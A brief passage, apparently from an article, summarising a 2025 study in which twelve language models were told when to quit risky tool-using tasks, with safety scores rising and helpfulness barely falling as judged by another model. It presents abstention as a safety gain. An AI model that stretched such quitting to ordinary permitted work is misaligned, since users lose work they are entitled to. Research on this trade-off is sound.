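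Language models can also abstain. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), whose work Plaut summarizes, told 12 models when to quit risky tasks that involved using software tools. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Another language model assigned these scores, and the researchers haven't yet compared their instructions with telling the models to be careful.
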